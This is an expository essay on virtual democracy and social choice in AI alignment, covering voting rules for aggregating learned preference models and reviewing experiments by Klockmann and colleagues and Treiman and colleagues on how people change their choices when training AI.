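*Virtual democracy* means learning a model of each voter and using the models to predict how each would vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed a four-step version in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. People first compare pairs of options, and an algorithm learns a model of each person from their choices. The system then merges these into one summary model. When a decision comes up, it uses the summary model to predict how the population would rank the available options, then applies a voting rule to choose one. They built it for self-driving cars facing unavoidable accidents, using answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

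Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in this system. In their summary model, each option has a typical utility plus random noise. The option with the highest typical utility wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The Borda count and many rules based on majority comparisons meet these conditions.

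But those rules disagree about the 100 colleagues, so no summary of this kind can describe them accurately. Merging the models removes the disagreement before the vote, so the important choice is how to merge them. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) raises fairness concerns about averaging voters' models and proposes that the individual models vote instead. This needs more data per person. Moral Machine respondents made only 13 comparisons each, too few for accurate individual models, so the paper has one model per country vote.

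In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues also skip the merging step, for a system that allocates food donations. They study collective fidelity by asking which voting rules give the same result on models' predictions of people's preferences as on the true preferences. Their models predict about 90% of comparisons correctly.

Suppose the 100 colleagues' stand-ins each get any comparison wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. In a majority vote, A then beats B only about 54% of the time, B wins about a third of the time, and the rest are ties. Under the Borda count, B's expected lead over A falls from 47 points to about 38. Random errors typically move that lead by only about 7 points, so B still wins almost every time.

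The majority vote is fragile here partly because it was so close. Kahng and colleagues prove more generally that, under the Borda count, if one option's average score is far enough above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. By contrast, for every rule that follows majority comparisons whenever these form a consistent ranking, they construct a case in which the predictions will probably reverse a pair of options despite substantial margins.

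This is a good reason to use the Borda count with imperfect stand-ins, but only if the group would accept the Borda count. If the 100 colleagues would have used majority vote, a Borda vote among their stand-ins reliably gives them the wrong outcome. The result also depends on errors being random and independent between voters. If every stand-in leans towards the same biased prior, as in Castro and colleagues' model of many users, adding more voters won't cancel the error.

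Kahng and colleagues favour the Borda count because it tolerates bad predictions, while Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning because it limits how much average utility can be lost in the worst case. A developer has to decide whether bad predictions or a large loss of average utility is the more serious risk for the people concerned.

### Choosing the rule openly

Training on data pooled from many people already applies some rule for combining their preferences, so there is a case for choosing that rule deliberately. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use voting theory to decide whose feedback to collect, what kind to ask for and how to combine it. The same questions come up when a company trains a model to follow a written list of principles, because somebody has to combine people's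 views into that list.

Developers can't use the theory to determine which rule is best, but they can use it to find out which desirable properties each rule lacks. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes how conditions like Arrow's help identify when a training method provably violates a property people want. A developer could then tell users, for example, that adding a bad option might change the decision.

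That warning is especially relevant if a language model also writes the options. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects in which a model reads people's opinions and drafts new statements that it predicts will get wider support. This can uncover compromises nobody had thought of, but it also gives the model influence over the list of options, which can determine the winner under the Borda count. Lazar and Manuali accept that language models could strengthen informal public debate, but they oppose using them in place of fair and transparent decision procedures, which people need because they disagree deeply and have unequal power.

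### Misreporting under a known rule

A drawback of openness is that people who know the rule can exploit it. If the 51 colleagues who want to keep the bonus learn that their stand-ins will use the Borda count, they can pretend to rank A over C over B. A still gets 102 points, but B falls to 98 and C rises to 100, so A wins. At least 48 of the 51 must do this for A to win.

The other 49 can retaliate. They already rank A last, so they can't lower its score. But if three of them pretend to prefer C to B, C gets 103 points and wins. The group then gives away the whole bonus, although all 100 people would rather have given half.

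Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF creates the same incentive, because it follows the Borda count. Someone who wants A to win would choose C over B whenever asked to compare them. In a large pool, one person's answers rarely change the result, so few people have much reason to lie. Klockmann and colleagues have tested in an experiment whether pooling changes how people train an algorithm. An organised group or one person with many accounts is a greater threat. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) argues that automated ethical decisions need protection against both lying and voting several times.

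Complete protection against manipulation is usually impossible. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, any rule that always picks a single winner from people's rankings is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation in some cases. Single-peaked preferences are again an exception. Suppose three people want to give 10%, 30% and 80% of a fund to charity. If their stand-ins take the average, the result is 40%, and the third person can raise it to about 47% by asking for 100%. With the median, the result is 30% whether she asks for 80% or 100%, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

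The 100 colleagues could use the median too, because their preferences are single-peaked in the amount given away. The median would be A, and nobody could get a better result by lying. But the median doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. In the first case in the score table, the group would keep the whole bonus, even though giving half has nearly twice the average score.

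## Experiments on training: choices that affect future people

People misreport their rankings to get the outcome they want, but even someone with nothing to gain might choose differently if she knew an AI was learning from her. If she normally keeps most of the money, she could share it because she doesn't want the AI to treat strangers the way she does. The AI would then learn preferences she doesn't usually act on.

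Klockmann and colleagues tested whether people adjust their choices when an AI trained on those choices will affect future people. They drew on Aristotle's idea that people are responsible for an action only if it originates with them and they know its consequences. People who train an AI often don't know the consequences, so the researchers explained the consequences to participants and varied who would bear them.

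### Thirty choices and one prediction

In the summer of 2020, 322 students from Goethe University Frankfurt took part online. Half (161) were dictators, and each kept the same receiver throughout. In ten of her 30 choices, the dictator was ahead of the receiver under both options, in ten she was behind under both, and in ten her choice determined who came out ahead.

In 18 of the 30 choices, the selfish option is better for the dictator and worse for the receiver. These *conflict choices* are the best measure of selfishness. In another six, the selfish option is better for both players, and in the last six, the choice affects only one player's payoff.

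The researchers paid both players for two choices: one picked at random from the dictator's 30, and the 31st, which the algorithm made. The algorithm's choice therefore counted as much towards their earnings as all 30 of the dictator's together. The dictator knew this before she started, which gave her a reason to take the training seriously.

The algorithm was a random forest, and each of its decision trees sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, a tree might check whether the alternative gives the receiver more than 500 points. If not, it predicts the selfish option. If so, it might then check whether the selfish option gives the dictator more than 900 points, and predict the selfish option if it does and the alternative if it doesn't.

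The computer worked out these questions from the dictator's own choices. Each forest had ten trees, which differed because the computer built each one from a random sample of the choices and, for each question, considered only about three of the eight payoff measures, also picked at random. The forest's output was the majority vote of its trees, so one tree with an odd rule had little effect.

### Five treatments

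Each dictator faced one of five versions of the experiment, or *treatments*:

- *Baseline*: the algorithm's choice affected only the dictator and her receiver.
- *Externality*: the algorithm also made a choice for a future pair of participants. Half of its training data for that choice came from the present dictator and half from the future one. The present pair's earnings did not depend on it. (An externality is an effect of a choice on people who took no part in it.)
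- *Offspring*: as in Externality, but the present pair also received half of what the algorithm gave the future pair. The present dictator got half of the future dictator's amount, and the present receiver got half of the future receiver's.
- *Offspring Switch*: as in Offspring, but with a 50% chance that the present dictator and receiver would swap these extra payments.
- *Switch*: there was no future pair, but there was a 50% chance that the dictator and receiver would swap their amounts from the algorithm's choice.

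The researchers expected dictators to be, if anything, less selfish in Externality than in Baseline. They expected more selfishness in Offspring than in Externality, because a selfish algorithm would benefit the dictator twice. They also expected the possibility of a swap to make dictators less selfish, especially in Offspring Switch.

### Which dictators became less selfish

The table shows how often dictators took the selfish option in the conflict choices. It also gives the weights on the receiver's payoff that best fit all the choices in each treatment. The weight is α when the dictator is behind and β when she is ahead.

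| Treatment | Dictators | Selfish share | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 66.0% | 0.082 | 0.395 |
| Externality | 34 | 68.3% | 0.070 | 0.341 |
| Offspring | 30 | 73.0% | −0.041 | 0.343 |
| Offspring Switch | 31 | 48.4% | 0.246 | 0.506 |
| Switch | 32 | 58.2% | 0.123 | 0.492 |

These figures come from the December 2021 working paper. A note in that paper swaps the meanings of α and β, but its formula and discussion use them as they are used here. The abstract of Klockmann and colleagues' 2022 journal version reports the same main finding but omits the word "significant", which the working paper's abstract uses to describe the increase in egalitarian decisions.

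Telling dictators about the future pair had no detectable effect. They were slightly more selfish in Externality than in Baseline, but a gap that small could easily arise by chance. Giving them a financial stake in the future pair's outcome had no detectable effect either. The selfish share was much lower when dictators might receive the future receiver's amount instead of the future dictator's. It was 48.4% in Offspring Switch, compared with 73.0% in Offspring, a gap that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

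The null result for Externality isn't very precise. With 34 dictators in each treatment, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in the selfish share of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 15. Knowing about the future pair could have made people moderately more generous without the experiment detecting it.

To see what the change in weights means for a decision, suppose a dictator has to choose between two invented allocations, with her own points first: X = (800, 400) and Y = (600, 700). She is ahead under X, so β applies, and behind under Y, so α applies. With the Baseline weights, the utilities are

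X: 0.605 · 800 + 0.395 · 400 = 642

Y: 0.918 · 600 + 0.082 · 700 = 608.2

and she chooses X. With the Offspring Switch weights, they are

X: 0.494 · 800 + 0.506 · 400 = 597.6

Y: 0.754 · 600 + 0.246 · 700 = 624.6

and she chooses Y. A stand-in that estimated her weights from her choices would give away €2 of her money after one kind of training and keep it after the other.

### Generosity without equality

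The dictators in Offspring Switch mostly became more willing to increase the combined total. When the selfish option had the smaller total, they took it 26.9% of the time, compared with 56.4% in Offspring. When it had the larger total, dictators in both treatments took it more than 90% of the time.

The change was only partly the move towards egalitarian decisions that Klockmann and colleagues describe. In ten of the 30 choices, the selfish option also left a smaller gap between the two players, often because the dictator was already behind and the other option would have put her further behind. Dictators took the selfish option in 82.3% of these choices in Offspring and 68.1% in Offspring Switch. Those in Offspring Switch were more willing to accept inequality at their own expense, which is why α rose.

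These choices are closer to those of someone who cares about total welfare and will give up a modest amount to increase it than to those of someone who wants equal shares. An AI system that concluded from them that the person it acts for wanted equal shares would make the wrong choices for her whenever she was the poorer of the two.

### How much of the change is self-interest

A dictator who cared only about money would also consider the receiver's amount if she might end up with it herself. Klockmann and colleagues therefore calculated how much self-interest alone would change someone's choices.

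Let D be the dictator's points under an option and R the receiver's. The calculation treats each choice as if it would determine all of the dictator's payments. In Switch, she receives D from her own choice, and either D or R, with equal probability, from the algorithm's choice. Her expected earnings are

D + ½(D + R) = 1.5D + 0.5R

A quarter of the total weight is on the receiver's points, so a purely selfish dictator would act as if α and β were both 0.25. In Offspring Switch, she receives D twice and then half of either D or R:

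2D + ¼(D + R) = 2.25D + 0.25R

Only a tenth of the weight is now on the receiver's points, so a selfish dictator would act as if both parameters were 0.1. Even 0.1 is probably too high, because only half of the training data for the future pair comes from her.

The next table applies these weights to the 18 conflict choices.

| Treatment | Selfish share if only money mattered | Actual selfish share |
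|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Externality and Offspring | 100% | 66.0% to 73.0% |
| Switch | 67% | 58.2% |
| Offspring Switch | 83% | 48.4% |

Dictators were more generous in Offspring Switch than in Switch, even though self-interest gave them less reason to be. In the example with X and Y, a purely selfish dictator in Offspring Switch would value X at 760 and Y at 610, so she would clearly prefer to keep the money.

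The researchers also compare Offspring Switch with Offspring. The possibility of a swap raised α by 0.287 and β by 0.163, and self-interest accounts for a rise of only about 0.1 in each. The evidence that something besides self-interest contributed is stronger for α. For β, the unexplained part is about 0.06, roughly equal to the standard error of the change, so it could well be noise.

### Which comparisons survive correction

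Klockmann and colleagues made five comparisons on each of four measures: the selfish share in all choices, the selfish share in conflict choices, α and β. With this many comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected the results using several methods.

The differences between Offspring and Offspring Switch remained significant at the 5% level on all four measures. The differences between Switch and Offspring Switch were much weaker to begin with. The difference in selfish share for the conflict choices had a *p-value* of 0.039, meaning a gap at least that large would arise 3.9% of the time if the treatments had the same effect. The p-value for α was 0.030, and β hardly differed between the two treatments.

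One of the corrections, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the findings. It multiplies the second-smallest of five p-values by 5/2, so 0.039 becomes about 0.098. The results for conflict choices and for α are therefore significant only at the 10% level. They are not significant under the stricter corrections, which limit the chance of even one false alarm.

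These corrections cast doubt on whether dictators became more generous because of the future pair. Only the comparison between Offspring Switch and Switch tests this, since both treatments have a possible swap but only Offspring Switch has a future pair. But Offspring Switch also has an extra payment, and the swap applies to that later payment instead of the one from the present pair's 31st choice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the future pair's effect.

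The corrections do much less to weaken the claim that money alone can't explain the results. If only money mattered, α and β would be 0.15 lower in Offspring Switch than in Switch, so even equal true weights in the two treatments would count against a purely financial explanation.

### The veil of ignorance

Klockmann and colleagues connect their findings to the political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that we find fair principles for a society by imagining that we must choose them without knowing our own position in it. Behind this *veil of ignorance*, we would have to take the interests of the worst-off seriously because we might be among them. The possible swap creates a small version of this uncertainty. The researchers suggest that it made dictators look beyond their immediate interests.

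The veil of ignorance hid very little, though, because dictators in Offspring Switch knew their position for both of their larger payments and were uncertain only about the smallest one. In Switch, half of a dictator's payments could be swapped, but the effect was smaller. If uncertainty about one's own position were enough, the effect should have been larger in Switch. Klockmann and colleagues respond that people may take up Rawls's perspective only when an independent future pair is also affected, but this relies on the comparison that the corrections weakened.

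They also consider that pessimistic dictators might have overestimated the chance of a swap or worried too much about losing from it. They find this less likely because a dictator who was behind would gain from a swap. They suggest asking participants what they expect, to help separate the two explanations.

Dictators also took longer to choose in Offspring Switch, averaging 13.9 seconds compared with 9.9 seconds in Offspring. Both averages include a compulsory three-second wait. They may have been thinking harder about fairness, but they may also have needed more time because the payment rules were more complicated. Klockmann and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

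### What the algorithm did with the training

The researchers tested the algorithm by training it on 24 of each dictator's 30 decisions and having it predict the other six. Its accuracy was about 81.8% overall, ranging from 78.0% in Offspring Switch to 84.3% in Baseline. Always guessing the selfish option would have been right about 67% of the time, so the algorithm had learned something about individual dictators. Klockmann and colleagues regard the overall figure as a lower bound, because the algorithm had all 30 choices to learn from when it made the real 31st decision.

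The dictators never made the 31st choice themselves, so nobody can directly check whether it matched their true preferences. When the researchers asked them how well it did, they rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average. But the 31st choice was probably an easy one. The computer picked it from six pairs of options. The selfish option had the larger total in all six pairs and was better for both players in three. When the selfish option had the larger total, dictators in every treatment chose it more than 90% of the time.

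The weights from every treatment in the earlier table also favour the selfish option in all six pairs. The average dictator in Offspring Switch would therefore want the same 31st choice as the average dictator in Baseline. If the forests predicted well, the more generous training probably had little effect on what the algorithm chose. The dictators could not have known this, because their instructions said only that the pair would be similar to the earlier ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people change their training data, but it doesn't show how much a future receiver would gain from the change.

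### A different result in the ultimatum game

In some settings, people seem to change their behaviour to train an AI. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as the responder, deciding whether to accept or reject a share of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a control group heard nothing about training.

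Participants who were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did. The two groups treated fair offers similarly. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

These participants might have wanted better offers for themselves later. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with an extra group, whose AI would make offers only to other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and did so at about the same rate as people who expected to meet the AI themselves. Self-interest does not explain this well, unless people hoped that others would do the same for them.

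Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same pattern across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the research, says the pattern held even when participants heard that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

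That last result makes it less likely that participants were mainly trying to protect future people. Kool told WashU that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without their thinking much about the consequences. The team had not asked participants about their motives.

Three follow-up experiments give this explanation some support. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including their own in some cases. They could earn more by accepting unfair offers during training, both immediately and later, if they made low offers to an AI that had learned to accept them. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation when they train an AI.

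### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

The studies used different control groups. In the ultimatum experiments, the control group trained nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of training an AI at all. In Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, every dictator trained an algorithm, including those in Baseline. Their Externality treatment therefore tests whether a future pair makes a further difference to someone who already knows that an algorithm is learning from her. If dictators became more generous as soon as they heard about the algorithm, the experiment would not have detected it, so both results could be correct.

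The participants also had different roles. A responder who is offered $2 out of $10 is the victim of the unfairness, and she punishes the person who made the offer by rejecting it. A dictator benefits from unfairness and has to give up her own advantage to teach the algorithm to be generous. Treiman and colleagues say that their finding may not extend to the dictator game.

It is also less clear what a considerate dictator should do for the future pair. If she trains the algorithm to be selfish, she harms the future receiver but helps the future dictator, who is in her position. The future dictator's own choices make up the other half of the training data, which could make the present dictator feel less responsible. By contrast, a responder who wants an AI to make fair offers helps other people in her position.

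The studies also gave participants different information about the training. In every round, Treiman and colleagues showed a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI. These reminders may have made people feel watched, although the researchers did not test the picture separately from the training. They also did not explain how the AI would learn, so participants could imagine that rejecting an offer would teach it a lesson. Klockmann and colleagues explained the random forest before the first choice and checked that participants understood where its training data came from.

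Being fair also cost participants less in the ultimatum experiments. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer could cost them at most 15 cents. Giving up the selfish option in a conflict choice cost a dictator between €0.40 and €3.60 if the researchers picked that choice for payment. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might care less about training a fair AI if more money were at stake.

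Finally, Klockmann and colleagues had much smaller groups, with 34 dictators per treatment. In the first ultimatum experiment, the training and control groups differed by roughly a third of a standard deviation in how often they accepted unfair offers. Klockmann and colleagues had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would probably have detected one as large as the gap in the second ultimatum experiment, which was nearly twice as big. The participants also differed. Klockmann and colleagues studied students, about 40% of them in economics, and economics students chose the selfish option about 7 percentage points more often than others. Treiman and colleagues recruited adults online, with an average age of 38.

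A dictator game in which some participants did not train an AI would test the first of these explanations, especially with a larger sample. Testing the others would require changing the stakes, the reminders or how the AI learns.

### Whether a stand-in should copy what people do in training

If people are more generous when they train an AI than at other times, an AI that copies their training choices perfectly will be more generous than they usually are. Testing it only on other choices from the same session won't reveal this, because those choices will be unusually generous too. The random forest's 81.8% accuracy has this limitation, since its training and test choices both came from people who knew an algorithm was learning from them.

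People's ordinary behaviour may also change. Treiman and colleagues invited their participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved differently, and the researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. A stand-in trained in the first session might therefore match its principal fairly well in the second, but partly because training it had changed the principal's behaviour. A researcher measuring individual fidelity would have to decide whether to compare the stand-in with the person before, during or after training.

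The choices a person makes when training an AI may be better or worse evidence of what she wants than her everyday choices. If she shares more because the AI will follow her example, she could be showing off, or she could be expressing a considered view of how strangers should be treated. An AI that makes everyday decisions for her should probably follow her everyday choices. But if she wants it to behave better than she does, her choices in training may be the best guide.

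Klockmann and colleagues, however, recommend giving machines explicit moral guidelines instead of having them only imitate people, because most dictators ignored the future pair unless they might be harmed themselves. This makes sense if the aim is to protect receivers and future participants, but a system that overrides the selfishness of the person it decides for is no longer that person's delegate. Somebody also has to choose the guidelines. The researchers say this choice should draw on both universal and culture-specific moral preferences, so developers would still need to find out what people want and combine their answers.

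They also argue that if people ignore the effects on others when they are the main source of an algorithm's training data, they are even less likely to respond to those effects when their data hardly matters. They examine this in a companion experiment where an algorithm learns from several people at once.

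## Experiments on training: data pooled from many people

If one person's choices make up 1% of an algorithm's training data, she can reasonably think they hardly affect what it does. She might then keep more money for herself than she would if the algorithm learned only from her. If the other 99 people do the same, the algorithm learns from 100 people who all act more selfishly than they would as its only trainer.

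Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval tested whether this happens in *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025). *Pivotality* is how far one person's data or vote determines the outcome. They expected low pivotality to work like the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others could help instead. Someone with little influence has an excuse for acting selfishly, because the result would be much the same whatever she did.

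The published article's abstract reports that pooling training data weakened people's social preferences. The figures below come from an earlier working paper, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022).

### Four ways to train the algorithm

The dictator game and the random forest were the same as in the experiment on future pairs, with 30 choices by the dictator and a 31st by the algorithm. The four treatments differed in whose choices the algorithm learned from and whom it paid:

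- *Full Pivotality*: the algorithm learned only from the dictator and decided for her own pair. This is the Baseline treatment from the earlier experiment, with the same 34 dictators.
- *Shared Pivotality*: the algorithm learned equally from the dictator and from one dictator in a past session. It decided for the present pair, and the past pair received half of the same amounts as an extra payment.
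- *No Pivotality*: the algorithm learned from the dictator and 99 past dictators, with a weight of 1% each, and decided for the present pair.
- *Full Pivotality-Others*: the algorithm learned only from the dictator but decided for a different pair. Another algorithm, which had learned from somebody else, decided for hers.

Pooling reduced a dictator's influence only over the 31st choice. In every treatment, the dictator made the other 30 choices herself, and any one of them could determine what she and her receiver earned.

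### What sharing the training did

The table gives the selfish share in the same 18 conflict choices as before. Each p-value is for the difference between that share and the one in Full Pivotality.

| Treatment | Dictators | Selfish share | p-value | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 66.0% | – | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 80.1% | 0.010 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 80.3% | 0.019 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
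| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 68.5% | 0.693 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Dictators chose the selfish option about 14 percentage points more often when they shared the training with other people. Most of the increase came from choices where the other option had the larger total payoff. In these choices, dictators took the selfish option 49% of the time in Full Pivotality, 62% in Shared Pivotality and 64% in No Pivotality. When the selfish option had the larger total payoff, they took it at least 93% of the time in every treatment.

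For example, one of the 30 choices was between 940 / 150 and 800 / 510, with the dictator's points first. The second option costs her 140 points and gives the receiver 360 more, so she prefers it if her β is above 140/500, or 0.28. The average β is above 0.28 in both treatments where she was the algorithm's only trainer and below it in both treatments where she wasn't. A system that used these averages to decide for her would give up €1.40 of her money only if she alone had trained it.

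### Responsibility or money

Pooling makes a dictator less responsible for the algorithm's choice, but it also reduces the effect of her choices on her own later earnings. Klockmann and colleagues thought the second change alone might make people more selfish, if they tried to compensate by taking more money straight away.

Full Pivotality-Others separates the two explanations. Its dictators had no influence over what the algorithm paid them, but each was fully responsible for what an algorithm gave another pair. Dictators in No Pivotality also had almost no influence over their own pay, so if money explained the effect, the two groups should have been about equally selfish. Instead, the dictators in Full Pivotality-Others behaved much like those in Full Pivotality, and the researchers concluded that responsibility was the cause.

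The most direct test compares Full Pivotality-Others with No Pivotality, because the two treatments differ in responsibility but have nearly the same financial influence. The working paper's main tables compare each treatment only with Full Pivotality, but they include the means and standard errors needed for this test. The selfish share differs by about 12 points (p ≈ 0.04). The evidence is weaker for the two weights, α (p ≈ 0.11) and β (p ≈ 0.06).

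The inference also relies on finding no difference between Full Pivotality-Others and Full Pivotality, and that result is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in the selfish share to a 15-point rise, so they don't quite rule out a financial effect as large as the whole effect of pooling. Two effects could also have cancelled out, if losing financial influence made dictators more selfish while deciding for strangers made them more generous. Klockmann and colleagues doubt this because dictators in the earlier experiment didn't respond to a future pair, but that result was imprecise too.

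The researchers' formula also gives a reason to doubt the financial explanation. In Full Pivotality, a choice counts once directly and again through the algorithm, which roughly doubles both players' payoffs. Doubling both payoffs doesn't change which option has the higher utility, so removing the second payment should only make choices a little more random. A financial explanation therefore has to include another motive, such as wanting to reach a certain level of earnings.

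The responsibility explanation is also incomplete. A dictator in No Pivotality had a good excuse for whatever the algorithm did, because she barely influenced it, but she was just as responsible as a dictator in Full Pivotality for the payment that came directly from her own choices. If she cared only about consequences, pooling gave her no reason to treat her receiver worse. She seems to have applied the same excuse to both payments, perhaps because each choice set a payment and also trained the algorithm, and she didn't consider the two effects separately.

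Dictators were equally selfish whether their data affected a past pair (Shared Pivotality) or nobody outside their own pair (No Pivotality), so harm or benefit to another pair doesn't explain the results well.

### One other trainer or ninety-nine

A dictator in Shared Pivotality supplied half of the algorithm's data, 50 times her share in No Pivotality. If selfishness had risen in proportion to lost influence, the selfish share in Shared Pivotality would have been about 73%, roughly halfway between the shares in Full Pivotality and No Pivotality, but it was 80.1%.

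This suggests that people respond more to whether anyone else contributes training data than to the size of their own share. If so, an AI trained on a married couple's choices could have the same problem as one trained on a hundred people's. The result also counts against the financial explanation, since these dictators still had considerable influence over their own later earnings.

The experiment was too small to establish this firmly. If the response were proportional, a gap as large as the one between 73% and 80.1% would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The difference between having one other trainer and having 99 could be up to 9 points in either direction.

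### What dictators expected from others

Dictators might have become more selfish because they expected the other trainers to be selfish. Klockmann and colleagues checked this in the three treatments where other people's data helped determine the dictator's payment. They asked each dictator to predict what an algorithm trained only on those other people's data would choose in four pairs of options, and paid 100 points for each correct prediction. The fourth pair varied between dictators, so the analysis uses only the other three.

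On average, dictators expected the algorithm to choose the selfish option in 1.8 of the three pairs in No Pivotality, 1.9 in Shared Pivotality and 1.6 in Full Pivotality-Others. These differences could be due to chance, so pessimism about other people doesn't seem to explain the effect of pooling.

Within each treatment, dictators who expected more selfishness from others were more selfish themselves. For each additional selfish choice they expected, the share of their own 30 choices that were selfish was 13.5 points higher in Full Pivotality-Others, 7.6 in Shared Pivotality and 5.3 in No Pivotality. All but the No Pivotality figure were statistically significant. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people who know they have no influence don't need to believe that others are selfish to justify their own selfishness.

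The data give only limited support for this conclusion. The relationship was weaker in No Pivotality than in Full Pivotality-Others, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Dictators also stated their beliefs after making their choices, so selfish people may have assumed that others were like them. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

### How well the algorithm knew its principal

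The researchers again measured the algorithm's accuracy on six held-back choices per dictator, this time adding any data from other people to its training. The next table compares its accuracy with that of a simple rule that always predicts the selfish option. The rule's accuracy follows from the error rates that Klockmann and colleagues report.

| Treatment | Algorithm | Always predicting the selfish option |
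|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| Shared Pivotality | 77.5% | 81.4% |
| No Pivotality | 86.2% | 79.9% |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 81.1% | 76.7% |

The algorithm was most accurate in No Pivotality, mainly because the dictators there were consistently selfish. It beat the simple rule by about 6 points there, compared with 14 in Full Pivotality, where it learned only from the dictator's own choices. In Shared Pivotality it did slightly worse than the rule. The other person's 30 choices outnumbered the dictator's remaining 24 in that test, and that person may have had quite different preferences. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably choose the pool of 100, even though the algorithm improved more on the simple rule when it learned from a single person.

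The problem did not show up in the dictators' ratings. On average, they rated how well the algorithm's choice matched their preferences at 4.2 out of 5. The ratings did not differ significantly between treatments, even though the algorithm in Full Pivotality-Others had never learned from the dictators.

A high rating was easy to get, because the 31st choice came from the same six pairs as in the earlier experiment, and the average weights in all four treatments favour the selfish option in each of these pairs. According to the published abstract, pooling leads to algorithms that favour selfish decisions, which is plausible for choices such as 940 / 150 against 800 / 510. The algorithm probably made much the same choices in every treatment.

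### How far to trust the result

Klockmann and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and a target of 30 dictators per treatment, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They recruited 61 dictators for the Shared Pivotality treatment because of the companion experiment, but analysed only the 34 who took part in the same period as the other groups.

Several of the p-values are close to 0.05. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for three comparisons, both effects of pooling on the conflict choices remain significant, with p-values of about 0.03, but the p-values for the effects on α, on β and on the selfish share in all 30 choices are between 0.06 and 0.09. Economics students also made up 34% of participants in Full Pivotality, compared with about half in each treatment with shared training. Adjusting for this and other background differences lowers the estimated effect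 of pooling on the selfish share in all 30 choices from 7–9 points to about 6 points, and the adjusted estimates are significant only at the 10% level.

Both effects are measured against the same 34 dictators in Full Pivotality, so both would look larger than they are if those dictators happened to be unusually generous. But the dictators in Full Pivotality-Others were different people and behaved similarly. Dictators in the earlier experiment's Externality treatment, who were also the only trainers of their own pair's algorithm, had a similar selfish share of 68.3%. Combining the two Full Pivotality groups gives a selfish share of 67%, compared with 80% for the two groups that shared the training. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. Nobody planned this comparison beforehand, but it makes a fluke less likely than the separate p-values suggest.

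*Pivotal or Popular*, a study outside AI by Gee, Kiyawat and colleagues, also found that it matters whether a person's choice decides the outcome. In its laboratory experiment, enough donations from a group would trigger a matching gift. People whose own donation would trigger the match were more than twice as likely to give. But their donations also achieved more, so they had a good reason to give that has nothing to do with excuses.

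The dictators in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment were all students who knew that they were training an algorithm and how much their data counted. Many people who produce training data know neither. A shopper who doesn't know that an algorithm is learning from her purchases can't feel less responsible for what it does. The result is therefore most relevant to people who knowingly train an AI, for example by rating a chatbot's answers. Klockmann and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

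### Which preferences should a stand-in copy?

The preferences people reveal depend on whether they expect their data to be pooled, so a better aggregation rule can't solve the problem. This differs from voting theory, which treats preferences as fixed and examines how the rule for combining them changes the result. Each dictator took part in only one treatment, but the groups were similar enough to suggest that the same person would choose differently under different conditions. If so, a developer has to decide which of those choices to treat as the person's preferences.

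One approach is to match the training to the decision the AI replaces. If an AI divides money for one woman, she would otherwise have been fully responsible for the choice, so the AI should copy the choices she makes as its only trainer. If it decides for 100 people who would otherwise have voted, each would have had little influence over the vote, just as each has little influence over pooled training. Pooled training might then produce the outcome they would have reached themselves, which is what collective fidelity requires.

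But the group may not want that outcome. Suppose each of the 100 would give up the €1.40 in the earlier example if she were deciding alone, but votes to keep it when 99 others are voting too. A stand-in that keeps the money matches the vote, but not what any member would have done alone.

Some would say that the generous choice is the more authentic of the two, because she made it while taking responsibility for the result. Others would say that people show what they really want once they have an excuse. Klockmann and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Dana, Weber and Kuang on how people exploit such excuses. Its title includes the phrase "an illusory preference for fairness".

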